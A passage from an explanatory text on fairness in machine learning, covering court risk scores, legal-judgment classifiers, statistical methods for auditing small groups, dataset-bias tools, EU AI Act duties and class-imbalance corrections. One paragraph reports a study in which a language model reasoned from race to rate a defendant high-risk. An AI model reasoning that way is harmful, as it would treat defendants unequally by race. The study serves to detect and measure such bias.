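The base rates are also uncertain, because arrest is a flawed proxy for crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that if rearrest is a biased measure, predicting it less accurately does not necessarily harm society. That is correct in principle, but nobody can calculate how much accuracy to give up without knowing the size of the bias.

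Which criterion matters more depends on how courts use the score. If a high score brings a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates mean that more people in one group are punished for crimes they would not have committed. Chouldechova says this argument does not apply to scores that direct people to extra support, because a high score may then benefit them.

### Small local samples

Local data can affect risk scores. COMPAS compares people with a local population, so the same answers may produce different scores in different places. Some counties also use locally developed tools. *National Tools*, part of a database of US pretrial assessments, counts 49 such counties in 22 states.

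A small county has few cases to build such a tool from, and even fewer to check it for bias. If the test data include 30 people from a minority group who did not reoffend, and the tool wrongly flags nine of them, the false positive rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 48%. ProPublica's figures of 23% and 45% both fall inside this range, so the county could not tell which one its tool was closer to.

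Even the Broward data were too small to give precise estimates for some groups. In ProPublica's adjusted analysis, the odds of getting a higher score were about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 1.8. For Native American defendants, the odds were four times as high, but the interval was 0.9 to 18.

NAPSA, an association of US pretrial services agencies, recommends transparent tools that have been checked against local data. Local checks are sensible because policing and populations differ from place to place. However, a small county may have to combine its records with those of similar counties to learn anything about its smaller groups.

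### What courts and agencies use in 2026

Risk scores are still common in the United States. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape* describes their use at many stages, from pretrial decisions to parole and probation. The National Center for State Courts' *About Risk Assessment* lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and dozens of local jurisdictions as users of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool from the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures.

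Some authorities check their tools against later outcomes. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) evaluated the PSA across New Mexico's judicial districts for the state's courts in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* includes validation studies of the PSA and three other tools, and recommendations for reducing bias in pretrial decisions.

Michigan planned to start testing a newer prediction system at selected men's prisons on December 1, 2026, according to *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026). The system uses continuously updated data to help assign prisoners to security levels, which affect their freedom of movement and access to education. It comes from Recidiviz, a nonprofit whose platform uses AI, but the predictions may not come from a neural network. The state expects its predictions of violence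 to become about 30% more accurate, but did not explain in its announcement how it calculated this figure. Even if accuracy improves overall, some groups of prisoners may not benefit.

General-purpose language models can also estimate reoffending risk. In an experiment in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025), a model wrote out its reasoning about one defendant from the COMPAS data more than once. One version relied on correlations with race and concluded that the risk was high, while another did not use demographics and concluded that it was low. A second network, trained to score the fairness of such reasoning, gave the second version a higher score, but in some other cases it gave lower scores to reasoning that led to unbiased decisions. These individual examples show that a language model can use race in this way, but not how often it does.

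### Learning from past judgments

To predict judgments, developers usually start with a language model already trained on large amounts of text. They add a new last layer with one output per possible decision. Then they train the model further on past cases, with the facts as the input and the court's decision as the label.

*FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) uses four collections of legal cases to test whether neural classifiers work equally well for different groups.

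| Source of cases | Number of cases | What the network predicts | Groups compared by |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | 11,000 | Which rights the court found violated | Defendant state; applicant's gender and age |
| US Supreme Court | 9,262 | Which of 14 subjects a case concerns | Type of respondent; liberal or conservative decision |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court | Over 85,000 | Whether the court approves a request | Language; area of law; region |
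| Chinese criminal courts | About 100,000 | Length of sentence, in six bands | Defendant's gender; region |

They measured performance with macro-F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one score for each label, then averages the scores so that rare labels count as much as common ones. The maximum score here is 100. The table shows five of the comparisons, with the number of training cases in brackets.

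| Comparison | Group with fewer cases | Group with more cases |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant state (European Court) | Other states: 48.7 (1,776) | Central and Eastern Europe: 70.2 (7,224) |
| Applicant's gender (European Court) | Women: 60.6 (1,507) | Men: 54.4 (4,187) |
| Language (Switzerland) | Italian: 65.2 (3,072) | German: 68.2 (35,458) |
| Area of law (Switzerland) | Penal: 83.4 (11,795) | Public: 56.9 (15,173) |
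| Defendant's gender (China) | Women: 60.1 (6,048) | Men: 60.3 (73,952) |

Results were clearly worst for the group with the fewest cases on only four of the ten characteristics the researchers examined. Women made up 8% of the Chinese training cases, but the network did almost as well for them as for men. Swiss public law had the most training cases of any area of law and the worst results. Chalkidis and colleagues cite more consistent decisions by Swiss courts as a possible explanation for the good results in penal law. More consistent decisions would make the data less noisy, so a network could predict outcomes better from the same number of cases.

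A shortage of cases may matter more for Italian, which accounts for 5% of the Swiss training data. In public law, scores for Italian cases were only about one point lower than for French cases, but in penal law they were 13 points lower. Several differences could explain the 21.5-point gap between European defendant states. The lower-scoring group had fewer cases, a larger change over time in which rights were at issue, and many more test cases with the label that was hardest for the network to predict.

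### Training that was meant to help weaker groups

Chalkidis and colleagues also tried five training methods designed to reduce such gaps. One put equal numbers of cases from each group in every batch, and another also gave more weight to the groups with the highest loss. The others penalised differences between groups or discouraged the network from encoding a case's group.

Across the ten characteristics, worst-group performance rose in 15 of the 50 comparisons with ordinary training and fell in the other 35, and no method was consistently best.

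The clearest success came from giving more weight to groups with high loss when the groups were the three Swiss languages. Worst-group performance rose from 65.0 to 69.9, and the average rose too. But when the groups were areas of Swiss law, the same method lowered the average from 69.4 to 57.5 and worst-group performance from 56.9 to 52.6. The gap between areas narrowed only because performance fell more in the stronger areas than in the weakest.

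### A 2026 study of human rights cases

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, October 2026) reports a more detailed test of one correction. The researchers trained LegalBERT, a language model pretrained on legal text, to identify which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights an applicant said a state had violated. The model does not predict whether the court upholds the complaint.

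The training data had 4,704 cases under the most common article, which guarantees a fair trial, and 41 under the rarest, which protects freedom of religion, a ratio of about 115 to 1. To detect more cases under the rare articles, the researchers used reweighting and chose a separate threshold for each article. With a threshold of 0.5 for every article, the network would have missed nearly all cases under the rarest ones.

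The researchers then added a penalty meant to weaken stereotypes. It is based on the psychological theory that people judge social groups by warmth and competence, and it pushes the model's representations of words with opposite meanings on these two scales further apart. They trained the network with and without the penalty from five random starts.

Their two measures of fairness were the gap between groups in the share of positive predictions and the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate. Court records do not label applicants by gender or ethnicity, so the researchers grouped the documents by whether they contained certain keywords.

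| Gap between groups, averaged over articles | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions, gender keywords | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |
| Positive predictions, ethnicity keywords | 11.9 points | 11.7 points |
| Error rates, gender keywords | 21.6 points | 19.3 points |
| Error rates, ethnicity keywords | 18.5 points | 20.3 points |

The changes were small, went in both directions and were similar in size to the variation between random starts. Macro-F1 also changed little, averaging 67.0 over five starts without the penalty and 65.6 with it. The penalty appeared to improve macro-F1 in one of the five starts, so a study that used only that start could have reported a benefit that did not exist.

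The penalty did affect explanations of the model's decisions. The researchers used a standard tool to pick out the words that seemed most important for each prediction, then checked whether the model would give a similar probability from those words alone. The probability changed more with the penalty, so the explanations had become less faithful to the model. Random pairs of words had the same effect. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that a change in a model's explanations is not evidence that the model has become fairer.

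The keywords are a weak point of the study. The gender keywords split the test set into groups of 931 and 69 documents by their wording rather than by whether the applicant is female or male. The ethnicity split is less uneven, at 136 and 864, but cases that mention refugees or Roma may involve different rights from other cases. If so, even a perfect classifier would make positive predictions at different rates for the two groups.

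The main fairness results also leave out the three rarest articles, because the test set had too few cases under those articles to measure fairness reliably. One of the three is the ban on discrimination, which had 16 test cases. The results therefore provide little evidence about fairness in the classes with the least data.

### When the past judgments were unequal

All these tests treat the recorded judgment or complaint as the right answer. Suppose a court approves 30% of requests from group A and 20% from group B, although the requests are equally strong. A classifier that predicted every decision correctly would make no errors in either group, so it would pass any test of equal error rates. If the court then followed its predictions, the unequal treatment would continue. A lawyer may still want this classifier to help tell a client what the court is likely to do.

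Researchers can also use classifiers to look for inequality in the judgments themselves. In *Equality before the Law*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) trained one network for each of seven Chinese regions, using the same number of criminal cases from each. These "virtual judges" then predicted sentences for the same test cases. If courts in every region sentenced alike, the predictions should roughly agree. The researchers put the seven predictions on a common scale and used their standard deviation to measure disagreement.

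Disagreement between regions ranged from 0.27 for intentional injury to 0.87 for providing venues to drug users, and tended to be lower for more serious crimes. Some disagreement is due to chance, because networks trained on different samples never match exactly. To estimate how much, Wang and colleagues randomly split cases from one region into seven sets. For traffic offences, disagreement was 0.13 within the region and 0.55 between regions, which is good evidence of regional differences. For theft, the figures were 0.26 and 0.38, so chance could account for much of the disagreement.

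In a similar comparison of cases with male and female defendants, disagreement was between 0.16 and 0.35. Wang and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is much smaller by gender than by region. But the gender test used only two networks, while the regional test used seven. Even if the networks differ equally, the standard deviation of seven predictions is on average about 1.6 times that of two. Adjusting for this raises the gender figure for theft from 0.22 to about 0.35, close to the regional figure of 0.38. For drug trafficking, the regional figure remains clearly higher.

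Sargent and Weber (2021), in *Identifying biases in legal data*, trained models for drug and theft cases in Cook County, Illinois. One imitated a "typical" judge, and others imitated a "fair" judge whose decisions had to satisfy a fairness criterion. The models were logistic regression and decision trees, not neural networks. In theft cases, the typical judge's predicted rate of charge reductions differed by 12 percentage points between groups. The difference was 3 points for a logistic regression model of a fair judge required to have equal rates.

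This gap doesn't prove that judges treated similar defendants differently, because the models used the charge, age, judge and police agency but not criminal record, which could legitimately affect a plea bargain. Sargent and Weber attribute part of the bias to the large number of Black men in the data, because gaps usually shrank when they balanced the training set. However, they balanced the two outcomes, not the demographic groups. In drug cases, 48% of defendants had their charges reduced, so balancing hardly changed the data, yet the gap in predicted reductions fell from 7 points to 2 with logistic regression. Such a large change after such a small adjustment suggests the estimates are unstable.

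## Detecting bias when the group is small

Developers usually test a classifier on a held-back part of the same dataset, so a group with few training examples tends to have few test examples too. With so few cases, an auditor can easily miss a serious performance gap or mistake a chance difference for bias.

### What 40 ill patients can show

Suppose a classifier catches 32 of a group's 40 ill patients, a sensitivity of 80%. A different 40 patients would probably have given a slightly different figure. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that about 95% of such ranges contain the true value. Here it runs from 65% to 90%. If the classifier had caught 3,200 of 4,000, it would run from 79% to 81%. Both ranges come from Wilson's formula, which works better than simpler ones in small samples:

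[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed sensitivity, n is the number of ill patients and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If 2% of patients have the disease and the group makes up 5% of a hospital's patients, the hospital would need records from about 40,000 people to find 40 ill members of the group.

A good overall result provides little reassurance about a small group. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI-based products*, give a formula for the lowest sensitivity that a group could have:

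lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / x

where x is the group's share of the ill patients. If overall sensitivity is 90%, a group with 14% of the ill patients could have a sensitivity of only 29%. For a group with less than a tenth of them, it could be zero. These are extreme cases, since the classifier would have to catch almost every case in everyone else, but the overall figure cannot rule them out.

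### How many patients an audit needs

Before an audit, a standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of ill patients needed in each group:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' sensitivities, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. In the table, one group's sensitivity is always 85%.

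| Other group's sensitivity | Gap | Ill patients needed per group | Patients per group if 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 20 points | 73 | 3,650 |
| 75% | 10 points | 250 | 12,500 |
| 80% | 5 points | 905 | 45,250 |

More data from the larger group helps only up to a point. Even with unlimited ill patients from that group, confirming the five-point gap would require about 430 ill patients from the smaller group.

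Walston and colleagues apply the formula to software that detects tuberculosis. To distinguish a sensitivity of 85% from one of 95%, a study needs 140 infected patients of each sex. The study they use as an example had 132 in total. They describe the calculation as having a precision of five percentage points, but the sample size it gives is only enough to detect a ten-point gap. Detecting a five-point gap would take about four times as many patients.

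An audit that finds no significant gap may have been too small to detect one. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of 40 ill patients in one group and 85% of 4,000 in another. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a 17-point disadvantage for the small group to a 7-point advantage. Reporting "no significant difference" would be correct but misleading, because the data are also consistent with a large disadvantage.

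### Testing twenty groups

Auditors usually compare more than two groups. If a classifier treats all groups equally and an auditor runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests has a limit of 0.25%. This makes real gaps harder to detect. Confirming the five-point gap would take about 1,720 ill patients per group instead of 905.

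Reporting only the worst-group performance has a similar problem. If a classifier has a true sensitivity of 80% in each of 20 groups, and each group has 40 ill patients, the highest and lowest measured sensitivities will typically differ by about 24 percentage points through chance alone. It is better to choose a few main comparisons in advance and treat any other gaps as hypotheses to test on new patients.

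### An audit, step by step

A hospital that wants to audit a classifier for detecting pneumonia in X-rays first has to choose which groups to compare and which measures to use. Besides age, sex and ethnicity, Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology* lists the scanner model, the imaging protocol, the X-ray view and the hospital's location as possible sources of bias. These can coincide with demographic differences, so if most older patients had their X-rays on one machine, an apparent gap between age groups might be due to the machine. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises making sure that the choice of scanner does not depend on patients' age. The measure should reflect the main danger, so the hospital should use sensitivity if that danger is a missed case and the false positive rate if it is unnecessary treatment.

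Next, the hospital uses separate data to set the threshold before it sees the test results. Otherwise it could pick a threshold that happens to make the gap look small. QUADAS-AI, a checklist for judging diagnostic studies, covers whether researchers set the threshold in advance, according to the review *Clinical Performance and Implementation of AI-Enabled Paediatric Ophthalmic Screening, Triage, Diagnosis*. The checklist also covers calibration and performance in different groups.

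The hospital then runs the classifier and reports, for each group, the number of ill and healthy patients and the error rates with their confidence intervals. It should also give a confidence interval for the difference in error rates between groups. A permutation test can show how easily chance would produce a difference that large. For the miss rate, the auditor shuffles the group labels among the ill patients thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled groups' miss rates differ by at least as much as the real groups' do.

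*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* applies this test in a simulated audit of two models. Logistic regression had a gap of 25.6 percentage points between men and women, with a p-value of 0.008, so chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The random forest's gap was 5.5 points, with a p-value of 0.57. The test could not distinguish this smaller gap from chance, but that doesn't prove the random forest is fair.

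Finally, the hospital checks calibration by group. With thousands of patients, it can compare predicted and observed risk at every level of risk, but for a small group it may only be able to compare the average predicted risk with the overall observed rate. Suppose the predicted risks in a group of 100 patients average 10%, and 15 of them have pneumonia. The interval for the true rate is 9% to 23%, so the classifier might be well calibrated for this group, or the true risk might be twice what it predicts.

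### When the disease is more common in one group

Some measures differ between groups even when the classifier works equally well for both. In this invented example, the groups differ only in disease rate. Ill patients' scores follow one bell curve in both groups, and healthy patients' scores follow another.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 10% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
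| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Precision | 47% | 14% |
| F1 (combines precision and sensitivity) | 59% | 24% |

Researchers often recommend precision-based measures for rare diseases, because they reveal how many alarms are false. That is useful within one group, but a comparison between groups then mixes the classifier's ability with the disease rate. An auditor can separate the two by recalculating precision at a common disease rate π:

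precision = sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

If 5% of each group were ill, precision would be 30% in both. The unadjusted figures still matter to patients, because a flagged person in group B has only a 14% chance of being ill.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, has the same weakness. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted skin images into clusters by appearance. The model's score was 0.024 in a cluster where 2.6% of lesions were malignant and 0.226 in one where 36.4% were. Lower is better, so they conclude that the model is less reliable for clinically severe cases. But a model that predicted the cluster's malignancy rate for every image in it would score 0.026 and 0.231. The malignancy rates therefore explain nearly all of the difference between the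 two scores.

AUROC avoids this problem, but it can be high even when the classifier's decision threshold is badly placed. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, found a set of chest X-rays on which a classifier had an AUROC of 0.82 but detected only 15% of enlarged hearts. AUROC can also overstate a classifier's performance when an auditor pools groups with different disease rates, as in the pneumonia study where recognising the hospital was enough to rank patients well.

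### Getting more from a small test set

Cross-validation is one way to make better use of scarce data. Developers divide the dataset into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat this until every part has served as the test set. This gives the group five times as many test cases as holding back a single fifth of the data would. However, the results come from five slightly different classifiers, not the one a hospital will use.

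The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of measures that have no simple formula for it. A computer draws patients from the test set at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a sample of the original size. It calculates the measure, repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times and takes the range of the middle 95% of results. Bissoto and colleagues use this method for AUROC.

Bootstrap resampling can understate uncertainty in a small group because it reuses the same few patients. If a classifier catches all five ill patients in a group, every resample will show a sensitivity of 100%, and the bootstrap interval will have no width. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of 57% to 100% for the same result. Auditors who use the bootstrap should also resample patients, not individual images.

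The shortage is worst where groups intersect. Masroor and colleagues include a dataset of 9,948 skin images, a tenth of them for testing. Dividing the test images by two sexes and four age bands leaves about 124 per group on average, and only some of those show cancer.

A multilevel model can borrow information from related groups. For older Hispanic women, it would first predict sensitivity from the results for older patients, Hispanic patients and women in general. It then takes a weighted average of this prediction and the group's own result:

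estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × prediction

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

In the second formula, τ is how much groups typically differ from their predictions, and σ²/n is the random error in the group's own result. Suppose the prediction is 78%, τ is 5 percentage points, and the classifier caught five of the group's ten ill patients. The weight w is about 0.13, so the estimate is 74%. If the classifier had caught 500 of 1,000, w would be 0.94 and the estimate would be 52%.

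This method prevents auditors from overreacting to a handful of errors, and its estimates are usually closer to the truth on average. But it assumes that a small group resembles related ones. If the classifier really fails half of older Hispanic women, an estimate of 74% hides the failure until more data arrive. An audit should therefore report the raw counts as well.

### Searching for groups nobody named

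A classifier may do badly on patients who share a feature that nobody recorded. Bissoto and colleagues tested a method for finding such groups in October 2026. They trained a network on 178,684 chest X-rays to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and then used a simplified version of an algorithm called DOMINO.

The algorithm starts with two kinds of information about each X-ray. One is a list of features from CLIP, a separate model trained to match everyday pictures with text. The other is the probability that the cardiomegaly network gave. The algorithm then sorts the X-rays into clusters, here 15 of them, and an X-ray is most likely to belong to the cluster for which this product is largest:

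P(cluster) × P(features | cluster) × P(network's prediction | cluster)^γ

A higher γ makes the clusters depend more on the network's predictions. The algorithm does not need diagnostic labels, so a hospital could apply it to new patients before their diagnoses are confirmed. Bissoto and colleagues formed the clusters on one set of 22,263 images and measured the network's performance on another 22,281.

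To check that the method can find real groups, the researchers added two artificial marks to the X-rays, a bright line and a hospital tag. In the training data, each mark appeared on 80% of images with cardiomegaly and 20% of the others, so the network could use them as shortcuts. The algorithm received no information about the marks, but it found separate clusters for images with neither mark, only the line, only the tag, and both. This was an easy test because the marks were designed to affect the network strongly.

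On the original X-rays, differences between the discovered clusters were much larger than those between demographic groups.

| Range across groups | Sex, age and race | Discovered clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% to 91% | 61% to 92% |
| Sensitivity | 43% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| AUROC | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

The clusters matched the X-ray view and the presence of medical devices more closely than demographics. One of the worst-performing clusters contained many patients with pacemakers. Another, with many heavy men, had a sensitivity of 10%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Some pairs of clusters looked alike in every recorded respect but had different error rates, so the cause may be something the hospital did not record.

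Part of the contrast in the table comes from the method. The algorithm uses the network's predictions to form the clusters, so it can group most of the high-scoring images together. In such a cluster, the network classifies nearly everyone as ill, which guarantees high sensitivity and many false positives. The cluster with the lowest accuracy fits this pattern, with a sensitivity and a false positive rate of 98% each, and about 61% of its patients had cardiomegaly. A well-calibrated network could produce the same result for patients with uncertain predictions.

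That cluster was also the only one whose AUROC differed significantly from the remaining images' after a Bonferroni correction. Limiting a group to similar scores tends to lower its AUROC, so this difference too may partly result from how the images were grouped. The study gives good evidence that a single threshold works very unevenly across kinds of X-ray, but weaker evidence that the network's ability to rank patients varies as much.

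The clusters also depend on the tool used to find them. Replacing CLIP with a version trained on medical images left the gaps similar in size but changed the groups. The new clusters included one of older patients, for whom the classifier's sensitivity was 17%, and the link with body weight disappeared.

Hidden clusters cannot replace an audit by age, sex and race. Masroor and colleagues report that their clusters matched demographic groups only weakly, although the share of patients over 60 ranged from 21% to 76% between clusters. One cluster had no malignant lesions, so the classifier's sensitivity could not be calculated for it.

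### Scanning a dataset before training

Auditors can also look for likely shortcuts before anyone trains a classifier. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed G-AUDIT for this purpose and announced it in July 2026, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026). Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues explain how it works in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025). G-AUDIT extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), a method for medical images.

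G-AUDIT calculates two numbers for each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph. "Utility" measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs of malignant lesions and 500 of benign ones, and a ruler appears in 400 of the first group and 100 of the second. Knowing whether a ruler is present lowers the uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to 0.72, so the ruler's utility is 0.28 before the tool adjusts for chance.

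"Detectability" measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. The tool trains a network to do this, using cross-validation so that every image contributes to the measurement. A classifier can use an attribute as a shortcut only if it can detect the attribute and the attribute helps it predict the label.

The researchers applied G-AUDIT to a collection of 25,331 skin images, leaving out those with missing information.

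| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's dimensions can reveal which camera or clinic it came from, even though they have nothing to do with cancer. The network could still detect the original dimensions after the researchers had resized every image to the same size. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic that use different cameras, with the cancer clinic often putting a ruler in the picture. A classifier trained on images from both clinics could learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer.

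Drenkow and colleagues estimated the possible damage by adding an artificial mark to the images and making it as informative as the real attributes. They then tested classifiers on images where the mark always indicated the wrong answer, and AUROC fell by about 0.2. Real shortcuts are harder to detect than this mark and seldom reverse completely, so the loss in practice should usually be smaller.

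The tool also works on text and tables. In doctors' notes, the medical specialty was a more likely shortcut than race or sex for two of three tasks that involved stigmatising language. Using specialty as a shortcut could still affect demographic groups unequally, since all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature.

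G-AUDIT can examine only recorded attributes, and a doctor still has to decide whether a flagged attribute is a shortcut or a genuine sign of disease. G-AUDIT is also narrower than an audit of errors. The utility of zero for skin colour means that skin colour did not predict malignancy in this collection, but a classifier trained on the collection could still be much less accurate on dark skin. AEquity, a tool from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, also looks for bias in datasets (*New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data*). Its developers tested it on medical images, patient records and a national health survey (*Mount Sinai AI tool detects bias in health datasets*, Becker's Hospital Review).

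### Missing records

Many datasets lack the information needed for even a basic audit. Yang and colleagues report that three of the five X-ray collections used to test CheXzero record age and sex but not race.

Auditors sometimes infer the missing characteristic, for instance from names or addresses, but mistakes in this step tend to make gaps between groups look smaller. If a fifth of the people in each of two inferred groups belong to the other, a true gap of 10 percentage points will look like 6.

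Studies that record patients' characteristics often leave out the results for each group. Walston and colleagues collected 545 studies of 252 commercial AI products for radiology. Only 77 of the studies, covering 52 products, reported both who the patients were and how the product performed for each group, according to Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026). Reporting results by group had not become more common over time. Among the tuberculosis datasets, 67% were at risk of being too small to compare men and women.

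### Who has to test

The US FDA clears many AI devices because they are similar to products already on the market. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) links only 34 of the cleared devices to registered trials that followed patients forward in time. Most of the studies it reviews were observational, with small, uniform groups of patients and limited subgroup analysis.

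The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that developers report performance for relevant groups, including by age, sex and race, but FDA guidance is not binding. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* describes stricter steps proposed by the researchers who reviewed 1,357 devices. Developers would have to report demographics before clearance and, after clearance, run trials with at least 2,000 patients and group comparisons planned in advance.

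That would be an improvement, but 2,000 patients is a small number for this purpose. If 10% have the disease and a group makes up 10% of the participants, the trial will include about 20 ill patients from that group. A measured sensitivity of 80% would then have an interval of 58% to 92%. Regulators could get more precise figures by requiring developers to keep counting errors by group after the product is in use.

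Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. High-risk systems include many medical devices and some systems that police and courts use. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, but the article sets no minimum number of people per group and no maximum gap in performance between groups.

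European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health, which makes some audits difficult. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act therefore lets developers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, document why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the storage period ends. This permission does not help if a hospital never recorded ethnicity.

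The 2024 text applies these duties from August 2, 2026 to the uses it lists in policing and the courts, and from August 2, 2027 to regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. It also proposed extending the permission to use sensitive data to AI systems that are not high-risk. Developers can confirm the current dates in the latest consolidated text.

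## Correcting for rare classes

Developers can correct for a rare class by changing the examples before training, the loss during training, or how they use the output afterwards. These corrections usually make a classifier flag more cases, so it catches more of the rare class but also raises more false alarms. It is less clear that the corrections help the classifier tell the classes apart, and in medicine they often make its probabilities far too high.

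### Before training: changing the examples

Resampling gives the network equal numbers of rare and common examples. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the main methods with 100 rare cases and 1,900 common ones. Random undersampling discards 1,800 of the common cases. Random oversampling draws repeatedly from the 100 rare cases until it has 1,900, so each appears 19 times on average.

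SMOTE, short for "synthetic minority oversampling technique", creates new rare cases instead of copying old ones. It takes a rare case x, finds the rare cases most similar to it (usually five), picks one of these, x′, and places a new case at a random point on the line between the two:

new case = x + u × (x′ − x)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1. If x is a 40-year-old with a 30 mm tumour and x′ is a 60-year-old with a 50 mm tumour, u = 0.25 gives a 45-year-old with a 35 mm tumour.

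Undersampling loses information. In one simulation by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, 1% of 2,500 people had the outcome. Undersampling left about 25 cases and 25 non-cases, and standard logistic regression with 24 predictors could not find a stable solution. *Osteoporotic hip fracture prediction from risk factors available in administrative claims data* stopped at a ratio of 3 to 7 to limit the loss of information. About 3% of people in its data had a fracture, so full balance would have meant discarding even more of the people without one.

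Oversampling keeps all the data but can cause overfitting, because the network sees the same few cases repeatedly. SMOTE adds some variety by interpolating between cases, but it can also create patients who could not exist. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) warn about interpolating between categories or between laboratory values that must stay within fixed limits. A patient interpolated halfway between a woman with one child and a woman with two would have one and a half children. Interpolating between the pixels of two X-rays produces something like a double exposure.

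Oversampling can also distort test results if developers do it before splitting the data, because copies of the same patient's record end up in both the training and test sets. *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation* notes that some published medical studies made this mistake, which makes oversampling look better than undersampling when it is not. Developers can avoid it by splitting the data first and resampling only the training set.

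Undersampling works better than might be expected of a method that discards data. Chatterji and colleagues compared it with the best published results on two image benchmarks with an imbalance ratio of 10. With ten classes, undersampling reached 84.6% accuracy and the best published result was 87.8%. With a hundred classes, the figures were 53.1% and 59.5%. On the hardest problems in their theory, where only the number of rare examples limits accuracy, undersampling reduces the error as fast as any method can as that number grows.

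### During training: changing the loss

Developers can instead keep every example and change the penalty for misclassifying it. In the table, y is the correct class, and p_y and z_y are the network's probability and raw score for that class. n_y is the number of training examples in that class, and π_y is their share of the data.

| Method | Loss for one example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Class weights | −w_y log p_y, with w_y proportional to 1/π_y | Errors on rare classes cost more |
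| Focal loss | −(1 − p_y)^γ log p_y | Examples the network already gets right count for almost nothing |
| Margin-based loss (LDAM) | −log [ e^(z_y − m_y) / (e^(z_y − m_y) + Σ e^(z_k) over the other classes) ], with m_y proportional to 1/n_y^(1/4) | Rare classes have to win by a wider margin |
| Logit adjustment | −log [ π_y^τ e^(z_y) / Σ π_k^τ e^(z_k) over all classes ] | Common classes get a head start in training, so rare ones need higher raw scores |

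If 2% of patients are ill, class weights make each ill patient count 49 times as much as a healthy one. Focal loss instead weights examples by difficulty, regardless of class frequency. With the usual γ = 2, an example with p_y = 0.1 has a loss about 1,770 times as large as one with p_y = 0.9, compared with 22 times under ordinary cross-entropy. This helps a rare class only if its examples are the difficult ones. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023) found little benefit in *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?*. At an imbalance ratio of 100, focal loss and ordinary cross-entropy both reached 70.4% accuracy on a ten-class image benchmark, and reached 38.4% and 38.3% respectively on a hundred-class one.

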